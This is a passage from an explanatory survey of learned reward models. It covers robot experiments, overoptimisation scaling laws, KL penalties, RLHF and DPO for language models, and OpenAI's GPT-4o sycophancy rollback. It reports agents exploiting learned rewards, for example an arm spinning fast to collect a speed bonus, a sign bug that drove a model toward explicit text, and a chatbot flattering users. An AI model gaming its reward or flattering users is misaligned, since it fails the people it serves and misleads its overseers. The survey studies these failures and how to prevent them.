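Tien and colleagues tested feeding and two other simulated tasks. In Reacher, an arm with two joints has to bring its fingertip to a target. In itch scratching, a robot has to scratch a particular spot on a person's arm.

For each task, the researchers trained an expert on the true reward and then made it act at random between 0% and 100% of the time. This produced 324 runs of varied quality. A program ranked every pair of runs by true return, which gave 52,326 correctly labelled comparisons. The researchers fitted a reward model to these and tested it on 1,770 comparisons from 60 other runs. They then trained new agents on the learned reward for a million steps, three times per task.

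In each pair of figures below, the first is for agents trained on the learned reward and the second for agents trained on the true reward.

| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success rate | True return | Learned return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% / 83% | −42.7 / −5.6 | 45.0 / 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% / 99% | −27.4 / 128.9 | 277.2 / 124.0 |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% / 97% | −47.2 / 248.4 | 16.6 / 10.3 |

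The Reacher robot folded its arm and spun very fast. In the training data, states with high reward had slightly higher joint speeds, so the reward model gave a small bonus for speed. The spinning arm moved much faster than anything in those data, so the bonus grew large enough to outweigh everything else. The itch-scratching robot turned the last section of its arm in circles while staying near the itch.

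On all three tasks, the agents that failed had a higher learned return than the agents that succeeded (last column). The learning algorithm had therefore found behaviour that the learned reward scored highly, so the failures were not caused by poor optimisation. The running "cheetah", a fourth task, was different. With the full set of comparisons, the successful agents had a learned return of 816 and the poor ones 191, so the reward model ranked them correctly and the poor results came from the learning algorithm.

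Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 6% to 60% on feeding, but only from 4% to 10% on Reacher and from 0% to 1% on itch scratching. The extra comparisons came from the same kinds of runs, so they covered little new behaviour.

### Distractors, noise and missing information

Many of the reward model's inputs were distractors, meaning they had no effect on the true reward. In Reacher, these included joint angles and speeds. Success fell almost in proportion to the number of distractors the researchers left in, and removing them all improved it greatly. Removing distractors did not help in the feeding task, because the misleading input there was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the reward model needs.

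Wrong labels also harmed the agent's performance more than test accuracy indicated. The experiments used four of the imperfect simulated labellers from *B-Pref*. With one of them, which picks at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, only about 3% of the labels were wrong and the reward model's test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels, but the agent's performance fell sharply. Across these experiments, some reward models with 99.5% accuracy on held-out comparisons led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%.

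Leaving information out of the reward model's inputs had the largest effect. In another version of the feeding task, agents trained on a learned reward succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model's inputs included what had happened to the food. Without that information, they succeeded 4% of the time, because they brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. Agents trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food themselves, so a reward model can need information that the agent does not.

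In the itch-scratching task, the reward model received all the relevant information but could not combine it. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right area, has moved far enough since the last contact and does not press too hard. Neither more data nor a larger network solved this. Performance improved greatly once the researchers added an input that recorded whether the robot had just scratched the itch.

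### Test error and policy regret

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, work out when a low test error guarantees a good policy. They measure a policy by its regret, on a scale from 0 for the best possible policy to 1 for the worst:

$$\text{Reg}(\pi) = \frac{\max J - J(\pi)}{\max J - \min J}$$

J is the true expected return. The reward model's error is its average error over the training data, as a fraction of the range of true rewards. The data count as safe if every reward model with an error of at most ε leads to a policy with regret below a limit L.

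Suppose a feeding robot has only three ways to act, and the reward model is wrong about the rarest:

| Approach | Share of the data | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the front, carefully | 60% | 1 | 1 |
| From the front, spilling some food | 39.9% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Behind the head | 0.1% | 0 | 2 |

The average error is 0.001 × 2 = 0.002. Only about 0.2% of randomly drawn pairs include the approach behind the head, so the reward model predicts at least 99.8% of comparisons correctly. But an agent that maximises the learned reward will always go behind the head, so its regret is 1.

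Fluri and colleagues prove that a low enough error does prevent this, provided the data include every action in every state. It is sufficient that

$$\varepsilon < \frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{\text{range}(J)}{\text{range}(r)} \cdot \min_{s,a} D(s,a) \cdot L$$

where D(s, a) is the share of the data in which the agent takes action a in state s. In the example, with L = 1, this requires an average error below about 0.0007. The exact threshold is 0.001, because the learned reward for going behind the head has to stay below 1. The guarantee depends on the rarest action in the data. A real robot has an enormous number of possible states and actions, so the permitted error becomes too small to reach in practice.

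They also prove a converse. If a policy with regret of at least L uses only actions that together make up less than ε of the data, the data are unsafe, because a reward model could be correct everywhere else and score those actions extremely highly without exceeding the permitted error. In some tasks, no data are safe. For example, if ε is 0.001 and 1,000 bad policies have no states and actions in common, at least one of them must make up 0.1% of the data or less. The researchers suggest that this may be true of chatbots, because a harmful answer can take so many forms.

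These worst-case results show that a misleading reward model could fit the data, but not that training would produce one. In a summary on the forum LessWrong, Lukas Fluri notes that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and leaves open how many observed failures have this cause. The robot experiments show that such failures can happen with ordinary networks and training methods.

### Training a new agent from scratch

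Researchers usually evaluate a learned reward by the performance of the agent trained alongside it. But that agent may do well only because new labels kept correcting the reward as its behaviour changed. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues therefore froze the finished reward models and trained new agents on them from scratch (*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, 2023). Ibarz and colleagues had already done this briefly in Atari games.

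On the cheetah task, each reward model learned from 2,000 simulated comparisons, collected over 50 rounds. The researchers varied how long the original agent trained between rounds, so its total training ranged from one million to eight million steps. When the original agent trained for longer, it ran better, but new agents trained on its reward model did worse.

The clips used in the comparisons may explain why. Most showed good running after eight million steps, whereas those from one million steps covered the whole range from poor to good. A new agent begins by moving at random, and a reward model fitted mostly to good running may give it little useful guidance on how to improve. McKinney and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and longer training did not have the same effect in a small grid world.

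In another grid world, a narrow doorway connected two rooms, and the agent earned reward for staying in the inner one. The original agent seldom visited the outer room, so the comparisons contained little information about it. Single reward networks sometimes gave high scores to places there, and some new agents went to them and earned almost nothing. Averaging five networks reduced these errors enough that every new agent did at least as well as the original. The original agent did about equally well with one network or five, so its performance did not reveal the difference.

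McKinney and colleagues argue that a method which produces a good agent but an unusable reward should count as policy learning. This matters if the developers plan to reuse the reward with a better algorithm or a different robot, but not if they only want that agent.

### Overoptimisation curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied how far an agent can optimise a learned reward before its true performance starts to fall. Measuring this takes a huge number of reliable judgements, which would be expensive to collect from people, so the researchers used a large reward model as a substitute for human judgement. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, and OpenAI had trained it on human preferences. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers written by a language model. The researchers fitted smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion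 parameters, to 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and a program picks the one with the highest learned reward. They measured how far each method had moved from the initial policy $\pi_0$ by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

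$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)}\right]$$

The KL divergence of the new policy from the old one is 0 if the two are identical, and it grows as the new policy favours answers that the old one rarely gave. For best-of-n sampling, it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 when n is 1,000.

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

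$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The α term describes the initial improvement and the β term the later decline. If α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at 1 when d is 2, which means picking the best of about 150 answers. With about 22,000 answers, d is 3 and the gold score has fallen to 0.75, even though the chosen answers have higher learned rewards. The researchers proposed the best-of-n curve using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

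Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in the true score mainly to answers moving away from the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers might be better throughout those data but become worse beyond a certain length. Random error alone cannot explain the decline. If the learned score were the true score plus independent noise, with both normally distributed, picking high learned scores would partly select for noise, so the true score would rise more slowly than the learned one but never fall. If the true score and the noise had equal variances, the true score would rise half as much as the learned one.

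Larger reward models allowed more optimisation and led to higher peaks. In reinforcement learning, α stayed nearly constant as the reward model grew, while β fell smoothly. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons; with fewer, reward models of every size were little better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons improved results, but training four times on the same ones did not.

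The size of the agent mattered less. Language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence. By contrast, Pan and colleagues found that some larger agents suddenly exploited hand-written rewards. However, Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes.

The gold model also makes the experiment easier than the real problem. It belongs to the same family of language models as the reward models fitted to its labels, so they may make the same mistakes. Its scores define the true reward, so the curves don't show any difference between those scores and what people want.

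### Later work on the curves

Methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, such as contrastive preference learning, have no separate reward model to exploit, but they still overoptimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. A curve of the best-of-n form fitted about equally well, so the data do not show which formula is right.

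Gao and colleagues could not find a simple rule for how the curves depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. In their theoretical model, rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the improvement over the initial policy is at most

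$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so the data cannot help an agent do better than picking the best of those. The best of N normal draws is about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln N}$ above average, which explains the logarithm. Moving further from the initial policy than the data can support brings no further benefit and risks exploiting errors, so K should grow roughly with the logarithm of M.

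They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score closely followed the square root of ln M. For the smallest reward model, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for the square root of M and 57.1% for M itself. Plain ln M did nearly as well, at 99.0%, and the advantage of taking its square root was statistically clear only for the larger reward models. Both rules imply steeply diminishing returns. If p is 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the theoretical limit by only about 37%.

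Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers that a fixed language model had already written. They did not train a policy or use human labels, so their rule has not yet been tested with either.

### Fresh labels

The oldest remedy is to collect new labels as the agent improves. The endless Pong rallies and the frozen Atari rewards described earlier show how much this can help. Gao and colleagues use their curve to estimate that refitting the reward model k times, at equal distances along the way, raises the final gold score by βd ln k. They did not test this estimate, which assumes that α and β stay the same each time and that the distances add up.

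New labels do not always correct a confused reward model. Tien and colleagues tested this in a preliminary experiment with 50 rounds. In each round, they took ten new trajectories from the current agent, compared them with one another and with the old ones, and updated both the reward model and the agent. Test error was very low, but the agent still performed poorly. Ten new trajectories per round may have been too few to change a model already fitted to a large set of older comparisons.

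### A penalty for leaving familiar behaviour

Developers can also keep the agent close to a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the policy it started from. The agent then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\hat{r}(s,a)\right] - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

A larger λ makes it more costly to depart from the reference policy. When the agent makes a single choice, as when a language model writes one answer, the best policy is

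$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{\hat{r}(s,a)/\lambda}$$

Suppose the feeding robot's reference policy chooses the three approaches as often as they occur in the data. With λ = 1, the trained robot goes behind the head only 0.3% of the time and is careful 71% of the time, up from 60% under the reference policy. With λ = 0.1, it goes behind the head 97% of the time. The right penalty also depends on the size of an unknown error in the learned reward. If the learned reward for going behind the head were 10 instead of 2, the robot would do so 91% of the time even with λ = 1.

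Fluri and colleagues prove that if the data cover every action and the reward model's error is small enough, the penalised policy will be better than the reference policy, unless the reference is already the best choice under the penalty. But for any fixed error and penalty, some data still allow a high-regret policy. For language models, they show that this can happen if every prompt has a bad answer that the reference policy gives rarely enough.

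In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early. It limited how far the policy moved, but at any given distance the gold score was no better than without it. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings. Tien and colleagues tried a version in which a second network estimated how far each step was from the labelled data. The agent learned to exploit that network too and performed even worse.

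### Pessimism about uncertain rewards

A KL penalty discourages all unfamiliar behaviour, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about it. Pessimism instead lowers the reward where the reward model is uncertain, for example by using the lowest score from an ensemble. Suppose the ensemble's three networks score a careful approach at 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and going behind the head at −1, 0.5 and 5. The average scores are 1.0 and 1.5, so an agent trained on the average will go behind the head. The lowest scores are 0.9 and −1, which favour the careful approach.

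Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Banghua Zhu and colleagues that a policy trained on the best-fitting reward can fail where one trained on a pessimistic reward estimate succeeds, provided the data cover the relevant behaviour. They also cite Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, who concluded that year that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. Ensembles are limited partly because their networks all learn from similar data. If almost every labelled run approaches from the front, all the networks may learn to reward forward movement, and their agreement will make the reward estimate look more certain than it is.

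### Asking labellers for reasons

A comparison does not record why the labeller preferred one clip. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) add a short explanation, such as "the cube is larger". In their main experiment, a simulated robot has to handle the larger of two cubes. The larger cube is always the same colour in the training data for each task, so a reward model can predict every training label from colour alone, but the colours are swapped in the test.

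A language model converts the reason into a list of numbers ψ, and another network converts the trajectory into a list φ of the same length. The program splits φ into a part that points in the same direction as ψ and a remainder:

$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\lVert \psi \rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}$$

Both $\phi_{\parallel}$ and $\phi_{\perp}$ contribute to the reward. Training uses only the reward from $\phi_{\parallel}$ to explain the preference, and it pushes the rewards from $\phi_{\perp}$ to be equal for the two clips. This reduces how much colour can account for the label.

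The table shows how often the reward models predicted the right preference after the colours changed, on the task of picking up the larger cube.

| Training | Inputs from the simulator, two tasks | Images, two tasks | Images, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons from one task | 54% | 17% | 17% |
| Comparisons from all the tasks | 60% | 17% | 53% |
| Comparisons with reasons | 82% | 71% | 96% |

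Accuracy of 17% is far below chance, which suggests that the reward model relied on colour. Training on four tasks helped even without reasons, because the larger cube was red in some tasks and blue in others. In the two-task setting, giving reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons produced 78% accuracy. Agents trained on these rewards also succeeded more often.

With simulator inputs and four tasks, however, the method did slightly worse than ordinary comparisons on pulling the larger cube. A program supplied all the labels and reasons, whereas human labellers may give vague or mistaken reasons, or miss the feature that influenced them.

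### Checking a learned reward before use

The learned rewards had high test accuracy in all the failures Tien and colleagues reported, so developers need other checks. EPIC distance, which Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced, compares two reward functions without training an agent. It first removes differences due to potential-based shaping and scale, which do not change the best policy. It then measures the remaining difference over a chosen set of states and actions. Reward functions that differ only in shaping and scale have a distance of 0.

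The choice of states and actions can reverse the result. Tien and colleagues measured the distance from the true reward both on the labelled behaviour and on what agents did during reinforcement learning:

| Reward model | On labelled behaviour | During reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| Accurate labels | 0.165 | 0.130 |
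| Noisy labels | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| Complete information | 0.165 | 0.309 |
| Missing information | 0.684 | 0.699 |

The larger network and the noisy labels looked better than their alternatives on the labelled behaviour but worse on the behaviour that mattered. Only the damage from missing information was obvious beforehand. EPIC also requires a known true reward, which limits it to research on benchmarks.

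The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) needs only human comparisons. It measures how well a reward function's ranking of trajectories agrees with a person's:

$$\text{TAC} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

P is the number of pairs on which the reward function and the person agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. $X_0$ counts pairs that only the reward function ties, and $Y_0$ counts pairs that only the person ties. If they agree on 12 of 15 pairs and there are no ties, the coefficient is 0.6.

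In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. Six saw the coefficient after every change and five did not. Agents trained on the first group's rewards landed on the target 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the second group's. The difference was statistically significant, but the groups were very small and results varied widely within them.

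The practitioners were writing rewards by hand, and the coefficient can reveal an obvious mistake in such a reward. It is less informative about a reward model that already fits its comparisons well. The feeding reward, for example, got 97.6% of its test comparisons right, which would give it a coefficient of about 0.95 if there were no ties. Muslimani and colleagues also turned the coefficient into a loss for training reward models. A model trained with that loss would need to be checked on separate comparisons.

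Developers can also use a saliency map to see how much a slight increase in each input would change the learned reward. For the feeding robot, moving the spoon forward increased the learned reward at almost every step, whereas a correct reward would decrease as the spoon moved further past the mouth. Someone who understands the task could notice this error before training an agent, although such errors are harder to notice when the inputs are images.

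The most direct way to check a learned reward is to freeze the reward model, train several new agents on it and watch what they do. This reveals behaviour that no labelled clip contains, and people can judge that behaviour without knowing the true reward. The check requires a full training run for each agent, and a good result applies only to the algorithm, amount of training and environment tested. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a reward model that closely matched the true reward in the environment where it was trained. In a new environment, it would have rewarded the agent for going to an object that destroyed the goal, leaving the agent with a true return of 0.

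## From robot clips to language models and software agents

The same method can train a language model if labellers compare written answers instead of clips. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model is the policy, the text so far is the observation, and the next token is the action. A labeller reads a prompt, such as a user's question, and says which of several answers is best. The reward model is usually another language model, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number.

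### What changes when the items are texts

Reward models for robots usually score every step, but those for text usually score only the finished answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) treats the task as a bandit problem, in which the agent makes one choice, receives one reward and stops. This removes some of the difficulties described in earlier sections.

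| Difficulty with clips of behaviour | With finished answers to the same prompt |
|---|---|
| Dividing a clip's reward among its steps | The reward model no longer has to do this |
| The missing constant | Harmless, because every answer gets exactly one reward |
| Clips that start in different states or stop halfway | Both answers follow the same prompt and both are complete |
| Behaviour that changes during training | Remains |
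| Labellers who disagree or make mistakes | Remains |
| Labellers who cannot see what matters | Remains, for example when an answer contains a false claim they cannot check |
| Agents that exploit errors in the reward model | Remains |

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding a constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy, even if the constant differs between prompts. If a reward model scores every answer to one prompt 5 points too high, the order of the answers and the gaps between their scores stay the same.

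Part of the first difficulty in the table now arises elsewhere. The learning algorithm must still determine which of several hundred tokens led to the single reward. The score also leaves out later turns of the conversation, so a question that clarifies what the user wants may score lower than a confident guess, even if the question leads to a better result two messages later.

### The first experiments

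In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with 774 million parameters. Reading a prompt takes time, so they asked labellers to choose the best of four answers instead of the better of two. They modelled this choice with the first step of the Plackett-Luce formula described earlier.

Two of the tasks were to continue a passage from a book in a positive tone or with vivid physical description. When the model was trained on 5,000 human choices for each task, labellers preferred its text to the original model's in 88% and 86% of cases, respectively. Training on more choices brought little improvement.

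Summarisation went less well. After 60,000 choices, the model mostly copied whole sentences from its source. These made up 71% of its summaries of Reddit posts and 98% of its summaries of news articles. Even so, labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones, by 96% to 4% on Reddit and 84% to 16% on news.

Ziegler and colleagues told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. The researchers suspected that some labellers also looked for copying as a quick way to check accuracy. The model learned the labellers' preferences, which differed from the researchers' own. For the Reddit summaries, a labeller and a researcher chose the same summary out of four only 38% of the time, compared with 61% for two researchers and 25% for random choices.

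### Collecting labels in batches

These experiments also tested whether labelling had to continue during training, as it did for the Atari agents. Continued labelling made no difference for tone and description, but it helped with summaries, where labellers preferred the model trained that way about 65% of the time. The researchers caution that training runs varied a great deal.

With continuous labelling, a fault in the labelling, the reward model or the reinforcement learning could stop the whole system. By the time the company supplying the labels had identified a careless labeller, the program might already have trained on that person's labels. Ziegler and colleagues therefore recommended labelling in batches. Labellers judge a large set of answers, and the developers train a reward model on these judgements, freeze it and train the policy against it. They then collect answers from the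 new policy and repeat the process.

Nobody corrects the reward model between batches, and Ibarz and colleagues had seen Atari agents exploit reward models left uncorrected in this way. The penalty for departing from a reference policy, explained in the previous section, limits how much the language model can change before the next batch.

### The sign error

While reorganising the project's code, the researchers introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward, so training pushed the model towards the text that labellers would rate worst. Reversing the reward would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, and the model sought low ratings while still writing natural language.

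The instructions told labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, but the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers slept through the run and found the problem only after it finished. They suggested giving every labeller a way to stop training, like the cord that workers on a Toyota assembly line can pull.

The model could write fluently without having the right goal. The reward model had learned enough about what labellers disliked to guide training towards it.

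### Summaries and instructions

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, switched to collecting comparisons in batches and worked more closely with the labellers, giving them detailed instructions, answering questions in a shared chat room and monitoring how often their judgements matched the researchers'. Labellers agreed with researchers on 77% of pairs, and researchers agreed with one another on 73%. These figures are for choices between two summaries, so they are not directly comparable with the earlier ones for choices among four.

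"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" (2020) reports 64,832 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Labellers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. Part of the improvement came from longer summaries. When the researchers controlled for length, preference for the models trained on feedback fell by about five percentage points, but labellers still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries about 65% of the time.

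Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from summaries to almost any request a customer might make. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for GPT-3, OpenAI's next large language model, to imitate. The contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data, because each answer appeared in several pairs. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from each prompt together.

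The resulting models were called InstructGPT. On prompts from customers, labellers preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to the original's in 85% of comparisons.

The labellers in this group mostly wanted similar things. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of preferences for labellers whose answers were in the training data, and 69.6% for labellers whose answers were not. Ouyang and colleagues describe the result as alignment to a particular group, mainly their labellers and researchers, rather than to human values in general. Labellers put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

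### Training without a separate reward model

These projects all trained a reward model and then ran reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) replaces both stages with a single round of supervised learning. Like contrastive preference learning, described earlier, it expresses the preference formula in terms of the policy's own probabilities.

The derivation starts from the previous section's formula for the best policy under a learned reward and a penalty for departing from the reference policy. With x as the prompt, y as the answer and β in place of λ for the strength of the penalty, the formula is

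$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. Nobody can compute Z(x) directly, because there are far too many possible answers. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards. Both answers have the same prompt, so the term containing Z(x) cancels:

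$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(h_A - h_B)}}, \qquad h_y = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Training adjusts the policy π to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. Suppose the policy now gives answer A twice the probability that the reference policy gave it, and answer B half. With β = 1, the formula predicts that labellers will choose A 80% of the time. With β = 0.1, it predicts only 53%, and to reach 80%, the ratio of A's probability to B's would have to be about a million times what it was under the reference policy. Small changes to each token can produce an increase that large, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each of A's 100 tokens becomes 15% more likely, A becomes about a million times more likely.

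DPO has no separate reward model, but $h_y$ is still a reward function. The paper's subtitle is "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". Anyone who has both the trained policy and the reference policy can use $h_y$ to score new answers. *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also writes this implicit reward as a sum over tokens:

$$h_y = \sum_{t} \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

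Here $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token t. The sum gives each token a reward, although labellers judged only whole answers.

Because DPO uses the same preference model and the same answers from labellers, it has most of the same weaknesses. If labellers prefer confident falsehoods, either method will train the model to produce them, and the overoptimisation curves in the previous section apply to DPO too. DPO's advantage is its simplicity, and Rafailov and colleagues reported that it did at least as well as PPO on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

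### When a separate reward model does better

An explicit reward model can still be worth the extra work because it often ranks new answers more accurately than an implicit one. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds from the same six language models, using the same comparisons and loss. They then measured how often each kind ranked unseen pairs of answers correctly.

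Explicit models were usually more accurate on answers like those in the training data, and on paraphrases or translations of them. The implicit models did as well or better on mathematics and programming, which were new to both.

Razin and colleagues attribute the difference to how strongly each kind of model depends on exact wording. An explicit model calculates its score from the network's internal representation of the answer, which tends to be similar for two answers with the same meaning. An implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens, so training that raises the reward for "the total is four" may leave the reward for "it adds up to 4" unchanged, or even lower it.

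A competing explanation is that an implicit reward model has a harder task because it must also be able to write good answers. The researchers tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. An implicit reward model learned to distinguish correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, slightly better than the explicit model's 98.0%, even though it could not produce a single correct route.

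The ease of checking may still help reinforcement learning in another way. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) examine why training a separate reward model should help at all, since it cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons used to train it. They found most support for the explanation that a rule for checking answers can be simpler than a policy for writing them, and so easier to learn from limited data. Reinforcement learning then has to search only among policies that are best under some simple rule. This result is compatible with the Hamiltonian experiment because it concerns the quality of the final policy, whereas that experiment measured the accuracy of the reward model.

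In theory, whether DPO or learning a separate reward model works better depends on the setting. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, construct a task in which only a few features affect the true reward, and learning a separate reward model requires far fewer comparisons than DPO. In other tasks, either method can do better, depending on whether the reward model or the policy is too limited to represent what people want. When both are limited in the same way, a version of DPO that collects new comparisons during training can outperform both methods. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, likewise concludes that the choice depends on the models, the amount of data and the errors in the assumptions.

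Practical comparisons are hard to interpret. In *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle diverse preferences, four explicit reward models averaged between 61.9 and 70.0, while an implicit one from a DPO-trained model averaged 55.4. But these models also differed in their training data. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) controlled the training conditions and found that a form of online reinforcement learning scored 8.9 percentage points higher than DPO at 1.5 billion parameters. The ranking of methods changed between 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, so a result from a small model may not hold for a larger one.

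### Sycophancy in GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The update flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of how the update came about.

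OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

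A small example shows how this can happen without any change to the primary signal. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan:

| Answer | Primary reward | Thumbs reward | Total with 30% weight on thumbs | Total with 50% weight on thumbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the flaws | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Praises the plan | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

Training favours the honest answer at the lower weight and the praise at the higher one, even though the primary reward still ranks the two correctly. OpenAI has not published its real weights, and it described its account as an early assessment. It did not report an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal.

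A thumbs-up also differs from the comparisons that trained InstructGPT, in which contractors followed written instructions to compare several answers to someone else's question. A user usually sees one answer, has a personal stake in it and may press the button because it was pleasant to read. In a comment quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, InstructGPT researcher Ryan Lowe wrote that including such data at all was risky, because he doubted that anyone understood all the ways it could go wrong.

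Contractors' comparisons can also favour answers that agree with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic analysed existing preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes rated a well-written sycophantic answer above a correct one. OpenAI's primary signal may have limited sycophancy, but comparisons do not automatically prevent it.

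OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. Its automatic evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, but the trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it had much the same bias as the new training signal. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded positively.

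By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI saw that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model), and over the following day or so it restored the previous version of the model. It later added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to change its training methods to steer the model away from sycophancy. Most of these measures improve the checks on a finished model but do not remove the incentive to flatter from the feedback.

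### Where reward models are still used

Developers now use automatic checks alongside learned rewards. For a mathematics problem with a known answer or a program with a test suite, a short piece of code can test whether the result is correct. Such a check takes almost no compute and applies the same standard every time. It also avoids a weakness of neural network reward models, which can mistakenly give high scores to outputs unlike those they were trained on.

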